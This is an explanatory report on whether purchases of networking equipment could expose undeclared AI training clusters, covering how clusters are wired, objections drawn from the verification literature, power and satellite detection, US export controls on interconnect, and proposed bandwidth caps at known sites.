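# Can Networking Equipment Reveal a Hidden AI Training Cluster?

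## How the chips in a training cluster are connected

A training cluster is a large group of chips that work together to train a single AI model. The chips are accelerators, such as Nvidia's GPUs, Google's TPUs and Huawei's Ascend chips, which are built for the arithmetic that AI needs. They exchange data constantly during training, so anyone who builds a cluster also buys switches, network cards, optical transceivers and a lot of cable to connect them. If governments ever agree to limit training, they will need a way to detect unreported clusters, and purchases of this networking equipment might reveal them. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp et al., 2025) identifies fast communication between accelerators as an important point for verification, because training a state-of-the-art system requires it.

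### Why one model needs many accelerators

Memory is the first resource to run out. A language model consists of billions of numbers, called weights or parameters, and training stores several other values with each one. Together these usually take 16 bytes per parameter, according to Hugging Face's *The Ultra-Scale Playbook*, a guide to training on large clusters. Two bytes hold the weight and two hold its gradient, which is the correction that training is about to make to it. Four hold a more precise copy of the weight, and eight hold running averages kept from step to step by the optimizer, the rule that applies the corrections.

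A model with 405 billion parameters, the size of Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, therefore needs 6,480 GB of memory before it processes any text. An H100, the Nvidia accelerator used as the common unit of computing power (the H100-equivalent), has 80 GB. Storing the numbers would fill 81 H100s, leaving no space for the intermediate results of the computation, which also need memory.

Time is the other constraint. The industry analysts Patel and Nishball (2024) estimate in *100,000 H100 Clusters* that training OpenAI's GPT-4 took about 2.15 × 10²⁵ operations, on about 20,000 accelerators of an older type running for 90 to 100 days. A single H100 would need around 1,700 years to do the same work at 40% of its peak speed, the rate they report for very large runs. Developers have used much larger clusters since GPT-4 came out in 2023.

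### One training step

Training repeats a short cycle. In the forward pass, the accelerators run a batch of text through the model and measure how far its predictions are from the real text. In the backward pass, they work backward through the model's layers, computing a gradient for every weight. The optimizer then moves each weight a little in the direction its gradient indicates, and the next batch begins.

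In a cluster, many copies of the model go through this cycle at once, each on its own slice of the batch. Each slice contains different text, so the copies finish the backward pass with different gradients. If each copy updated itself using only its own gradients, the copies would diverge, and the cluster would train many separate, weaker models. To prevent this, an operation called all-reduce adds the gradients from all the copies before the update and gives every copy the total.

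A common way to sum gradients across accelerators is to connect them in a ring. In a ring of four, each accelerator starts with its own full set of gradients, divided into quarters. Each sends a different quarter to its neighbour, which adds its own numbers to that quarter and passes the sum along. After three rounds, each accelerator holds a different quarter of the finished total. Three more rounds pass the finished quarters around the ring until every accelerator has all four. Each accelerator has then sent six quarters, or one and a half times the full set. With n accelerators, each sends 2(n − 1)/n times the full set. This approaches two as n grows, so adding accelerators to a large ring hardly changes how much each one sends.

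At two bytes each, the gradients of the 405-billion-parameter model come to 810 GB, and each copy of the model has to send about twice that, 1,620 GB, per step. This would take 32 seconds over one link of 400 gigabits per second, the usual speed in an H100 cluster. But each copy is spread over many accelerators, and each accelerator has its own link and handles only its share of the gradients. With 128 accelerators per copy, the all-reduce takes about a quarter of a second. It repeats at every step. By Hugging Face's figures, Meta trained its first Llama model on 1.4 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) in batches of about 4 million, which comes to about 350,000 steps.

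A quarter of a second matters only if the accelerators sit idle while it passes. They can send the gradients of one layer while they compute those of the next, so the network slows training down only when sending takes longer than computing. The online textbook chapter How To Scale Your Model's *How to Parallelize a Transformer for Training* works out where the line falls. Let B be the number of tokens in the batch, X the number of accelerators that share it, C the operations per second of one accelerator and W the bytes per second of its network connection. For a layer whose matrices measure D by F, the backward pass takes 8BDF/(XC) seconds of computing, and the all-reduce takes 8DF/W seconds. The size of the layer cancels, and the accelerators stay busy as long as

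B/X > C/W.

The left side is each accelerator's share of the batch. For Google's TPU v5p, with traffic along one direction of its wiring, the right side is about 2,550 tokens. A batch of 4 million tokens could then keep roughly 1,600 accelerators busy, and a batch of 60 million, the top of the range Hugging Face gives for recent models, could keep about 23,500 busy. Halving the network's speed would halve both numbers. A developer can compensate with a larger batch, but only up to a point, because the model learns less per token when batches are very large. Faster chips raise C, so they need a faster network to keep the same number of accelerators busy with the same batch.

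### Four ways of dividing the work

The arrangement above, in which copies of the model split the batch and add up their gradients, is called data parallelism. In a common variant, each accelerator stores only part of its copy and fetches the rest just before using it. Data parallelism generates a lot of traffic, but most of it can overlap with computation, so it can run over the slower and longer links of a cluster.

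Tensor parallelism splits each layer's matrices across several accelerators. Each computes a partial result, and the accelerators must combine these results several times per layer before any of them can continue. They can't do other work while they wait, so tensor parallelism runs over the fastest links available, typically those inside one server or rack.

In pipeline parallelism, each group of accelerators holds a few consecutive layers of the model and passes its output to the group holding the next layers. Only that output has to travel between groups, so the ordinary network between racks can carry it.

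Expert parallelism applies to mixture-of-experts models, which contain many alternative sub-networks ("experts") and send each token to only a few of them. The experts sit on different accelerators, so every accelerator has to send tokens to every other in an all-to-all exchange. *InfinitePOD* (Shou, Liu and colleagues, 2025) groups this traffic with tensor parallelism, on the fastest links. But *Collective Communication for 100k+ GPUs* (Si, Balaji and colleagues, 2025), which describes the system Meta used to train Llama 4, places it one level further out, alongside pipeline parallelism.

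Large runs combine these methods. In the layout that Patel and Nishball describe for H100 clusters, tensor parallelism runs inside each eight-accelerator server, pipeline parallelism between servers in the same well-connected "island", and data parallelism between islands. The size of the group with the fastest connections strongly affects training speed. Shou and colleagues simulated the training of Llama 3.1 405B on 131,072 accelerators. The cluster did useful work at 18.5% of its peak speed with tensor parallelism across 64 accelerators, but at only 5.5% with tensor parallelism across eight.

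### Scale-up and scale-out

A cluster therefore has two networks for this traffic. The scale-up network joins accelerators inside one server, rack or pod so tightly that they work almost as a single unit. The scale-out network joins the servers, racks or pods to each other through switches.

Manufacturers usually give scale-up speeds in terabytes (eight terabits) per second, counting both directions, and scale-out speeds in gigabits or terabits per second, counting only one. The table uses the same units and counting method for both speeds in two recent Nvidia racks, with figures from StorageReview for the 2025 rack and from Nvidia's specification for the 2026 one.

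| | GB300 NVL72 (2025) | Vera Rubin NVL72 (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Accelerators in one scale-up network | 72 | 72 |
| Scale-up speed per accelerator, both directions | 1.8 TB/s | 3 TB/s |
| Scale-out speed per accelerator, one direction | 0.8 Tb/s | 1.8 Tb/s |
| Scale-out speed per accelerator, both directions | 0.2 TB/s | 0.45 TB/s |
| Scale-up speed as a multiple of scale-out | 9 | 6.7 |

Older descriptions of Vera Rubin, such as Tom's Hardware's *Examining Nvidia's 60 exaflop Vera Rubin POD*, give 3.6 TB/s for the scale-up network. At the end of October, Amir (2026) reported in *Nvidia forced to dial back key bandwidth targets on Vera Rubin hardware* that Nvidia had since lowered its target.

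Nvidia's scale-up network, NVLink, connects accelerators through special switches in the same rack. A Vera Rubin rack has nine trays of these switches. Google's TPUs instead form a torus, a grid whose edges wrap around, in which each chip is wired directly to its neighbours and passes on traffic meant for chips further away. A torus can grow much larger than a rack. Shou and colleagues give 8,960 chips for the TPU v5p. At that size the distinction between scale-up and scale-out becomes less clear, and *On Topology's Role in ML Training Performance* (McClure, Wilson and colleagues, 2026) compares the torus directly with the switched networks normally used for scale-out.

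Those switched networks are Clos networks, which are tree-shaped and have many parallel routes between any two points. Each accelerator connects to a leaf switch, the leaf switches connect to a layer of spine switches, and a big cluster adds a third layer on top. The network is non-blocking if every layer has enough capacity for all accelerators to send at full speed at once. Owners of very large clusters rarely pay for a network that is non-blocking throughout. Meta's network for more than 100,000 accelerators, which Si and colleagues describe, has 2.8 times less capacity between its large zones than within them. In an earlier version, the gap was sevenfold. The network spans several neighbouring buildings. Compared with a message inside one rack, a message takes 7 times as long to reach another rack in the same zone, 15 times as long to reach another zone and 30 times as long to reach another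 building.

Most sites also have a third, slower network, the frontend, which brings in training data and carries saved copies of the model to storage. It is much like any data center's network. According to Patel and Nishball, in 2024 one major company used its frontend to carry training traffic between islands, and Google used its frontend to carry it between TPU pods.

### The path of one message

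When an accelerator in an H100 server sends a piece of gradient to an accelerator several racks away, the piece first goes to a network card, which cuts it into packets, addresses them and sends them off. The card is sold as a circuit board that slots into a server and has a cable socket on its outer edge. An H100 server usually has eight, one per accelerator. The number of cards is growing. The newest Nvidia rack has 144, up from 72 in the previous one, according to the blog post *Vera Rubin NVL72* (2026). Those cards come as part of the rack, so the buyer may never order them separately. Some accelerators don't need a card. *HCCL* (Bland, Antunes and colleagues, 2026) describes one, Meta's MTIA 300, which has its networking in the same package as the chip.

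The signal leaves the card as electricity, which at these speeds does not travel far through copper. A copper cable is enough for distances under about 3 metres, and owners like copper because it is cheap, reliable and gives off little heat. Longer links use an optical transceiver, a metal module about as long as a finger that plugs into the card's socket and turns the electrical signal into pulses of light. Transceivers are graded by reach. "Multi-mode" modules cover up to about 50 metres, "single-mode" modules reach from 500 metres to 2 kilometres, and "coherent" modules go further still. Patel and Nishball estimate that single-mode modules can cost roughly two and a half times as much as multi-mode ones, and coherent modules more than ten times as much. The grade of transceiver on an order is therefore a clue to the size of the site.

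The light travels through a glass fibre to a second transceiver, which turns it back into electricity at the port of a leaf switch. A switch is a flat metal box that fits into a rack, with rows of ports across its front. It reads the address on each packet and forwards the packet through the right port. If the destination is connected to the same leaf switch, the packet goes straight there. Otherwise it goes up to a spine switch, and perhaps to a third layer, then back down to the destination's leaf switch. In a three-layer network the packet crosses at most six links, and if all six are optical, it is converted to light and back six times. Another network card then writes the data into the memory of the receiving accelerator, which adds its own gradients and sends the sum on.

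Switches for this job follow one of two standards, InfiniBand or Ethernet. InfiniBand comes from supercomputing. Ethernet is the general standard in offices, homes and data centers, and AI clusters use very fast versions of it. Nvidia offers both for Vera Rubin. A newer design, co-packaged optics, builds the optical parts into the switch, so the switch end of a link needs no plug-in transceiver. The trade site Hashrate Index lists Nvidia's Spectrum-6 Ethernet switch, which can move 102.4 terabits per second, as having co-packaged optics.

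All of these parts also fail. Patel and Nishball calculate that if each link lasted five years on average, the first failure in a new cluster of 100,000 accelerators would come after about 26 minutes. Owners store spare parts on site and presumably keep buying more as long as the cluster runs.

### The hidden cluster

Suppose governments agree to limit training. The agreement might cap the size of a training run or require owners to report every cluster above some threshold. A declared site is a data center that its owner has reported. A hidden cluster is an unreported group of accelerators large enough for the agreement to cover. O'Gara and colleagues explain that even a party that intends to comply may break the rules if it suspects its rivals of cheating, simply because it fears falling behind.

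A large cluster is hard to hide completely. Patel and Nishball estimate that 100,000 H100s need more than 150 megawatts, several times the demand of the largest supercomputer in the US national laboratories. Someone will notice the power lines and cooling, so the owner needs an innocent explanation for them. The type of building is weak evidence of what it contains. In 2024, xAI was openly converting an old factory in Memphis into a data center because power was so hard to find elsewhere.

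The three most natural cover stories are a bitcoin mine, an industrial load and an ordinary cloud data center, and each conceals something different. A bitcoin mine is a hall full of machines that compute around the clock to earn cryptocurrency. An owner who claims to run one admits to the electricity, the heat and the computers, and misstates only what kind of computers they are. Claiming an industrial load, such as a smelter or a chemical works, explains the electricity and some of the cooling, but the owner denies having any large computing operation on the site. An owner who claims to run an ordinary cloud data center may admit to nearly everything, perhaps even the accelerators, and misstate only what the computers are used for, saying that they run business software or do inference, which means answering requests with existing models.

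In all three cases the accelerators are disguised, meaning they are at a known place under a false description. Miscounting is a separate problem, in which the tally of chips made, sold and located is wrong. It can happen without any disguised building. O'Gara and colleagues point to evidence that large numbers of accelerators have reached countries where US export restrictions apply to them. They also mention people who bought consumer graphics cards in bulk and connected them for AI training, against Nvidia's terms. A register of only data-center accelerators would omit those cards. A declared site may also hold more accelerators than its owner has reported.

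The two problems are linked because inspectors without an accurate count might not know that there was anything to look for. If they knew that, say, 50,000 accelerators were unaccounted for, they would have a reason to investigate the cover stories.

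## The case for and against networking equipment as evidence

Inspectors who doubt a count of accelerators could check it against sales of networking equipment. If the sellers' books show far more of this equipment than the declared sites contain, there may be a hidden cluster somewhere. The argument has five premises:

1. Training a frontier model, one at the leading edge of capability, requires a dense, fast network between accelerators.
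2. The activities that an owner might claim as cover, such as bitcoin mining, do not require one.
3. Only a few firms make the parts.
4. Buying the parts leaves records that inspectors can get.
5. Those records do not depend on any count of accelerators, so they can expose an error in it.

The argument fails if any of these is false. If training didn't need the network, a company that had bought none of the parts could still have a hidden cluster. If bitcoin mines and factories bought the same parts, inspectors would find many purchases, nearly all of them innocent. If there were hundreds of manufacturers, inspectors couldn't tell whether a company had bought nothing or had bought from a firm they had overlooked. And if purchases left no usable records, inspectors couldn't trace the parts, however distinctive they were.

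Without the last premise, inspectors might still catch a bitcoin mine with the wrong equipment, but they would have no check on the chip count. Suppose the chip count and the network records each miss half of all hidden clusters. Only a quarter would escape both if the misses were unrelated, but up to half could if the same smuggler handled the accelerators and the switches. If half did, the network records would have caught nothing that the chip count missed.

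### Where the premises come from

Nobody seems to have published this whole argument, or claimed that the network is the hardest part of a cluster to hide. Several works on verification contain parts of the argument, usually for another purpose.

O'Gara and colleagues make the clearest case that training needs a dense network, though they limit the point to "current training techniques". They want to use this need to check how owners have wired clusters that inspectors already know about, rather than to find unknown ones. Yonadav Shavit came closer to that second use in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023). He noted that data-center accelerators differ from consumer graphics cards mainly in how fast they can exchange data. He suggested that if developers learned to train large models on consumer cards, governments might regulate the high-capacity switches needed to connect them.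 But governments would be controlling switches rather than searching for them, and only as a fallback if controls on accelerators stopped working.

The premise about cover activities has the least support. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, note that data centers have "many specialized components, not just AI chips". Suppliers' public statements and private documents could therefore help reveal hidden AI data centers. A part that only data centers buy would expose a cluster posing as a smelter, but not one posing as an ordinary data center. O'Gara and colleagues evidently expect fast networks to have other users, since they list how to restrict networking equipment without hurting those users as an open question.

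Writers on verification who say that few firms control the supply usually mean the supply of chips. O'Gara and colleagues name TSMC, which manufactures accelerators, Nvidia, which designs them, and ASML, which builds machines for chip factories. A concentrated chip supply doesn't necessarily mean that few firms control the supply of switches, transceivers and cables.

Records have more advocates. Wasil, Reed and colleagues (2024), in *Verification methods for international AI agreements*, include customs data among ten verification methods. Governments would search import and export records for a sudden surge in high-performance GPUs "or other critical components" bound for a region of concern, and compare it with what the region's declared sites need. A country could do this without the suspect's permission. They cite as a precedent Blue Lantern, a US programme under which the State Department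 checks arms exports before it grants a licence, before the goods ship and after they arrive. Wasil and colleagues do not name switches or transceivers, but a dense network is plainly a critical component of a training cluster.

Mauricio Baker had already proposed, in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023), that inspectors look for undeclared data centers by monitoring the procurement of equipment for building and running them. A forum post, *AML for AI as a verification mechanism*, proposes a method based on how banks look for money laundering. The method would search trade records for server equipment and for orders split between companies, then combine the results with data on building permits, job adverts, and electricity and water use.

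Even purchases of restricted hardware can leave a public record. C4ADS's *AI Chips Fact Sheet* (2026) lists restricted US-designed hardware that appears in Chinese government documents from July 2025 to January 2026. One contract, for a medical AI platform at Peking University's Health Science Centre, included an Nvidia Quantum-2 QM9700, an InfiniBand switch of the kind that training clusters use. But the university bought through official channels and wasn't hiding, so the contract doesn't show whether hidden clusters leave similar records.

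Network records are appealing as evidence because chip counts are so uncertain, although nobody in this literature claims that the two are independent. The research group Epoch AI estimates with 90% confidence that smugglers moved between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025. Its median estimate, 660,000, is about 3% of the world's stock and roughly what the developer xAI had at the time. At the top of the range, smuggled accelerators would make up most of China's AI computing power. The top is more than five times the bottom, so network records would be useful even if they only narrowed the range.

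### The objections

Some of the best objections come from the same literature. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) doubt that a violator needs one big cluster. In their example, 20 data centers with 5,000 H100s each together do the work of one with 100,000. Even if the split added 30% to the cost, they argue, a government determined to break an agreement could afford it. Each site would still need a fast internal network, but a simpler one. Small H100 clusters generally need only one or two layers of switches and short-range transceivers, according to SemiAnalysis, Patel and Nishball's firm. Each site's orders would be smaller and more like those of other buyers. Low-communication training, in which groups of accelerators combine their results only occasionally, could reduce the need for networking equipment further.

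Another objection is that ordinary cloud computing could provide cover for a hidden cluster. Google's Amin Vahdat told DatacenterDynamics that training needs enormous bandwidth, and so does inference "at some scale". Scher and Thiergart cite a figure that more than 80% of the electricity used in data centers in 2024 went to work other than AI, so a search for data-center equipment in general would mostly turn up sites without accelerators. The strength of this objection depends on what the buyer claims to be doing. Suppose that 500 companies each buy enough switches for 10,000 accelerators, and one of them is hiding a cluster. Based on the purchase alone, the chance that any given buyer is the one hiding it is 1 in 500. But if a buyer claims to run a bitcoin mine, the same purchase is close to proof that it is hiding a cluster.

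Customs officers see only what crosses a border. Wasil and colleagues list local manufacture as a weakness of customs analysis for chips, and it may be a bigger weakness for networking equipment, since China already has large makers of both switches and transceivers. Foreign buyers might still notice longer delivery times. TIME's *Every AI Datacenter Is Vulnerable to Chinese Espionage, Report Says* quotes a prediction that delivery times for Chinese generators and transformers will lengthen "mysteriously" as China diverts them to its own use. A shortage of transceivers could be a similar clue, but a weak one, because a boom in openly declared data centers would also lengthen delivery times.

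The records are also coarse. A supply balance compares the equipment sold with the equipment at known sites. If S is the number of parts sold, K the number at known sites and k the number that each accelerator needs, then

hidden accelerators = (S − K)/k.

The estimate of hidden accelerators is a small difference between two huge totals. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) puts the world's stock of frontier AI chips at 20.2 million. At that scale, a 1% error in the figure for parts sold would throw the estimate off by about 200,000 accelerators, enough to hide two very large clusters or to suggest two that don't exist. Spare parts alone might cause an error of that size. A balance for one country over one year would have a much smaller error, but only if inspectors could also track the parts that cross its borders.

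A sale also does not show how the buyer will connect the parts. A draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute would treat accelerators as a single cluster if more than 25 gigabits per second can pass between them. Parshall (2026), in *Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring*, calls that limit unenforceable at the time of sale.

Networking records are also less independent of accelerator records than they appear. Nvidia's newest racks have network cards and scale-up switches built in, so a smuggled rack will be missing from records of those parts as well as records of the racks. Switches and transceivers outside the rack are better evidence because they are bought separately. But Nvidia sells some of those switches too, and a smuggler who can obtain thousands of accelerators can presumably obtain switches by the same route.

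Baker and colleagues place suppliers' information among 15 supplementary mechanisms that they consider either very limited in scope or clearly possible to evade. They add that evading a weak mechanism may trigger a stronger one. For example, an owner who built a data center underwater to avoid satellites might have to hire one of the few companies that have done it before, whose employees might reveal it. The same reasoning applies to switches, because an owner who avoids the usual sellers has to involve other people, any of whom could become an informant.

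A more basic objection is that inspectors should simply track the accelerators. Scher and Thiergart prefer this to looking for data centers because accelerators are what an agreement would regulate, fewer than 20 factories are needed to make them, and an inspector who visits a suspicious data center will end up looking for accelerators anyway. Baker and colleagues similarly choose to account for computing power rather than electricity because electricity has so many other uses. Switches also have many other uses. Supporters of network records can accept all of this, because they need the records only as a check on the accelerator count. The check would be most useful for accelerators that companies sold before any tracking began, when buyers also had less reason to disguise their orders.

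### Which part of enforcement fails first

Koopmanschap and Barten's analysis suggests where this kind of check is most needed. They divide enforcement into three problems: preventing violations at monitored sites, ensuring that new accelerators go only to those sites, and finding existing undeclared accelerators. For each, they look for a breaking point, the cluster size below which the available measures stop working.

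They expect control of monitored sites and new accelerators to remain fairly effective as clusters shrink. In the worst case, inspectors can cut the power to a monitored site, and governments can halt production at the handful of factories involved. Finding undeclared accelerators has no such fallback and becomes intractable first. A smaller site looks more like an ordinary building, and there are more ordinary buildings to search.

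Satellite detection has the clearest lower size limit. Koopmanschap and Barten consider it reliable above about 10 megawatts, or roughly 10,000 H100-equivalents, and the main clue is the cooling. A site of that size fits into about 2,000 square metres but needs an array of cooling towers, which would look odd on such a small building. In the United States, 43% of commercial buildings larger than 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, compared with 3% of smaller ones. A site with 1,000 H100-equivalents can use air-cooled chillers like those on hospitals and supermarkets, and one with 100 fits inside a 12-metre container.

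The 10-megawatt figure comes from a single study of satellite images. Its classifier found every site above 10 megawatts and missed all four smaller ones, but four sites are too few to establish where between 3 and 10 megawatts detection begins to fail. The figure also applies only if the owner isn't trying to hide the site. If the owner is, Koopmanschap and Barten can't rule out hidden sites of 10,000 or even 100,000 H100-equivalents, though they think the larger size would be hard to conceal.

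Violations become easier to hide over time. Scher and Thiergart cite an estimate that better algorithms cut the computing power needed for a given capability by about two-thirds every year. At that rate, a model that took 10,000 H100s to train in 2022 would have taken only about 1,000 two years later, and a rule aimed at a fixed level of capability would soon have to cover sites too small for satellites to pick out.

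Koopmanschap and Barten have to rely on chip counts to set an upper limit on hidden clusters. Researchers have traced 15.7 million of the 20.2 million accelerators to an owner, and Koopmanschap and Barten expect that further work would leave around a million unaccounted for. Less is known about where the accelerators are, since a catalogue of large sites located only 15% of the total. A second, independent record would be useful here, but none of the detection categories they compile from eight earlier proposals concerns networking equipment. They do mention sales records in general, and they warn that smaller sites leave less information of every kind, which presumably includes orders for switches.

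### Power, heat and buildings

Once a cluster is running, its network is easier to hide than its power use, its heat or its building. A training run's traffic stays on the site's internal network, as Koopmanschap and Barten note, so nobody outside can see it. Inspectors have to detect the equipment when somebody buys or ships it, or go inside the site.

A cluster's power use can be detected for as long as it runs. Parshall calculates that even 16 H100s, with their cooling, draw about 26 kilowatts day and night, as much as 20 American homes. Most businesses use far less power at night than during the day. Of 796 buildings that averaged more than 50 kilowatts in one set of measurements, only six had a load nearly as steady as the cluster's. A small cluster on its own meter should therefore stand out. Koopmanschap and Barten, however, think that a steady 100-kilowatt load would go unnoticed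 among millions of commercial customers, because many of them run refrigerators or telecoms equipment around the clock. Parshall's measurements suggest that such steady customers are rarer than that, although the 796 buildings are not a representative sample. A statistical model of American buildings that is meant to be representative also contains almost none.

A utility in British Columbia has already carried out a search of this kind. By the early 2010s, cannabis growers in the province were stealing about 850 gigawatt-hours of electricity a year, at about 4,000 sites at the peak. Parshall estimates that each site used about as much electricity as a cluster of 16 H100s. The utility compared the power flowing into parts of its grid with the power recorded by customers' meters, looked for discrepancies, and cut the theft by more than 80%. A supply balance for switches would work the same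 way, but the utility had meters on its lines, many of them accurate to a fraction of a percent, and there is no equivalent metering for switches.

Power use is much less informative when the owner has a good cover story. Parshall finds that a cluster sharing a meter with a larger business would not show up directly. In many scenarios, the search would take about as many inspections as the US workplace safety agency carries out each year, some 30,000. The analysis excludes off-grid sites that generate their own electricity. It also assumes that bitcoin mines are already declared and open to inspection, which removes one of the most natural hiding places. Koopmanschap and Barten cite a count of 137 cryptocurrency mines in the United States, some as large as 500 megawatts. By their ratio, a mine of that size could power about 500,000 H100-equivalents. The owner of a cluster inside such a mine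 would struggle to explain thousands of optical transceivers.

A better power meter could also help inspectors spot training passed off as inference, the disguise that network records are likely to handle worst. The power draw of a training run rises while the accelerators compute and falls while they exchange gradients, about once a second. In *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) built a detector for this rhythm and tested whether it could tell training from inference. With a meter on the whole site taking at least two readings a second, it caught at least 96% of undisguised training runs, at a false-alarm rate of 1%. With a day of readings, it still caught at least 87% of runs that used the best disguise they tried. These results come from simulated data, and other equipment with a similar rhythm can set the detector off. Inspectors also need a reason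 to put a meter on a particular site, which a suspicious order for switches could give them.

Heat and buildings have the advantage that satellites can look for them without anyone's permission. Wasil and colleagues think infrared images are especially promising because the heat from a large cluster is hard to mask, though they concede that an underground site would be harder to find. Both clues become weaker below about 10 megawatts. Even above that, they show only that a site contains a lot of hot machinery, which is also true of a bitcoin mine.

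The claim that the network is the hardest feature to hide is therefore hard to defend. However, if a cluster is disguised as a bitcoin mine or a factory, the network may be the hardest feature to explain, provided that somebody has a record of it.

### Where the two sides disagree

Most of the dispute is about checkable facts. One is how much networking equipment a cluster needs per accelerator, and whether a site with 5,000 accelerators needs nearly as much per accelerator as a site with 100,000. The supporters' argument depends on the amount staying high at smaller sites, while objectors expect it to fall. Another is who else buys the equipment. The supporters' argument is strong if bitcoin mines and factories buy almost none, but weak if a cloud company doing only inference orders the same switches and transceivers in the same quantities as a developer training a frontier model.

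The two sides also disagree about whether customs codes distinguish a transceiver for an AI cluster from one for a telephone network, and whether manufacturers' figures, including Chinese ones, are complete enough for a supply balance with an error of a few percent or less. Finally, they disagree about how much of the network a developer could give up before training became too slow or too expensive. A government that wanted to break an agreement would probably tolerate a 30% increase in cost but might not tolerate a tenfold increase.

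## The case for limiting interconnect at known sites

Some researchers would rather use the network to control known sites than to find hidden ones. They would limit the interconnect (the links between accelerators) at those sites and measure the traffic to confirm that the limit holds. With a low enough limit, the owner could still run existing models for customers but couldn't train a large new one.

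Limiting interconnect at known sites avoids most of the dispute about who else buys switches and what customs data show, because inspectors who can enter a site don't need its purchase records. It still depends on the premise that training needs a dense, fast network.

### The 600 GB/s export rule

The United States began restricting interconnect in October 2022, as part of its controls on chip exports to China, and changed course a year later. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022) required exporters to get a licence for any chip that could exchange at least 600 GB/s with other chips and had a processing score of at least 4,800. The 600 GB/s threshold covered all of a chip's connections, in both directions, except those to ordinary memory. The processing score is the number of operations per second, in trillions, multiplied by the number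 of bits in each operation. A chip that performs 300 trillion 16-bit operations per second scores exactly 4,800, and an H100, at 989 trillion, scores 15,824. The bureau, part of the US Commerce Department, would refuse most licence applications.

Because a chip had to meet both conditions, a manufacturer could avoid the rule by slowing down the links without reducing the chip's processing power. Nvidia did this with the A800 and H800, versions of its A100 and H100 for the Chinese market. *Where the Chips Fall*, a guide to US export controls from the think tank CSIS, gives link speeds of 400 GB/s for the A800 and 300 GB/s for the H800. Published figures for the H800 differ, but Nvidia designed both chips to stay below 600 GB/s.

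The threshold mainly affected the scale-up network. The usual scale-out connection in an H100 cluster runs at 400 gigabits per second, which is 100 GB/s counting both directions, or a sixth of the threshold. A Chinese company could therefore connect thousands of H800s through switches at the normal speed. Communication was somewhat slower inside each server, where tensor parallelism runs, but the rule did not limit the size of the cluster.

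CSIS argues that the bureau relied too much on interconnect, because the threshold was easy to get around. A manufacturer could understate a chip's speed, or sell the chip with a "configurable" speed that the buyer could raise later. The rule partly answers this criticism, since it covered any chip "programmable to have" the restricted speed. But it defined a chip's speed as the highest figure in the manufacturer's own manual or brochure, which supports the point about understatement. CSIS adds that the bureau underestimated how much a developer could achieve with large numbers of weaker chips.

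The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) dropped the interconnect bandwidth condition and added one for "performance density", the processing score divided by the area of the chip, according to the law firm Baker McKenzie. Without a density limit, a buyer could combine many small chips to match one restricted chip. The processing threshold stayed at 4,800, as the law firm Wiley notes in *BIS Strengthens Export Controls Targeting China's Acquisition of Semiconductor Equipment*, but a chip that reached it now needed a licence however slow its links were. This brought the A800 and H800 under control. CSIS describes the change as a cut in the threshold from 4,800 to 1,600, but the lower number applies only to dense chips. Export Compliance Daily quotes the bureau as saying that it widened the scope because chips below the old limits were still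 useful for training advanced AI with military applications.

A separate part of the export rules, on supercomputers, still refers to how computers are connected. The Bureau of Industry and Security said in 2023 that a supercomputer typically has thousands of processor cores in one place, joined by a fast network such as InfiniBand or Ethernet. Computers working together over the internet across long distances don't count. One company complained that a Chinese site could buy its equipment while below the supercomputer threshold, then quietly grow past it using parts from other suppliers. The bureau replied that it would keep naming supercomputer operators on its list of restricted organisations, and that it didn't expect exporters to collect statements from every computer user in China.

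That complaint applies to any limit imposed at the point of sale. The seller knows how fast a chip can communicate but not what the buyer will eventually connect it to. A limit at the site applies to the finished network and can be far stricter than any limit a manufacturer would build into a chip for general sale.

### Fast links inside a pod, slow links out

Gabriel Kulp and colleagues proposed one such limit, called "fixed set", in 2024. As O'Gara and colleagues describe it, a manufacturer would assemble accelerators into a pod, and each accelerator could exchange data at high speed with others in the pod but only very slowly with anything outside it. The owner could run a model inside one pod but would struggle to combine many pods for a large training run. The chips would check for unauthorised changes, such as altered firmware or an extra accelerator, and stop working if they found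 any.

O'Gara and colleagues also describe a looser version with an adjustable cap. Each accelerator would have a cryptographic identity and a limit on how many others it could communicate with, and only a regulator or another trusted body could authorise a higher limit.

Both designs have unsolved problems. Accelerators in large clusters fail often, so a fixed pod needs a secure way to accept replacements. It is also unclear which component should enforce the limit. Cluster-management software can monitor the whole network, but the owner runs it. A switch or network card can detect only the devices connected directly to it. Tampering with a few devices might also be enough to link pods that are supposed to be separate.

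A fixed set would also not cover the millions of accelerators already in use. Scher and Thiergart therefore suggest a version that owners could add to existing data centers. Special networking equipment at the edge of each pod would have a physical switch with two settings, such as 1 megabit per second and 400 gigabits per second. Inspectors could check the setting in person or through security cameras without learning anything about the model, its code or its training data.

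To choose the slow setting, Scher and Thiergart compare how much bandwidth training and inference would each need. In their example, a pod has 128 H100s, enough to hold one copy of Llama 3.1 405B in the layout Meta mostly used. After every batch, each pod has to send its 810 GB of gradients and receive the combined result. Meta's cluster took about 6.2 seconds per batch, so the traffic comes to 131 GB/s in each direction.

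Inference needs to move only text in and out of the pod. The model has a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens, so 17 bits are enough to identify any one of them. Meta reported that 16 accelerators could read about 5,000 tokens per second. At the same rate, 128 accelerators could read 40,000, which requires

40,000 × 17 ÷ 8 = 85,000 bytes per second, or 85 kB/s.

Ordinary training therefore needs about 1.5 million times as much traffic as inference. Scher and Thiergart assume that low-communication training could reduce the training figure 10,000-fold, to about 13 MB/s. A limit of 1 megabit per second, or 125 kB/s, would allow inference but still make a low-communication training run about 100 times slower. They offer this limit as an illustration, and the 10,000-fold reduction is their least certain assumption.

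The margin is smaller for pipeline parallelism, because the pods exchange the results of the model's layers instead of its gradients. Scher and Thiergart consider an owner who claims to be running inference on 128 pods but is training one very deep model across all of them. If the results for each token are 5,000 numbers of 16 bits each, a limit of 1 megabit per second lets through only 12.5 tokens per second. Compressing the results 100-fold would raise the rate to 1,250, still about 2,000 times slower than Meta's training run.

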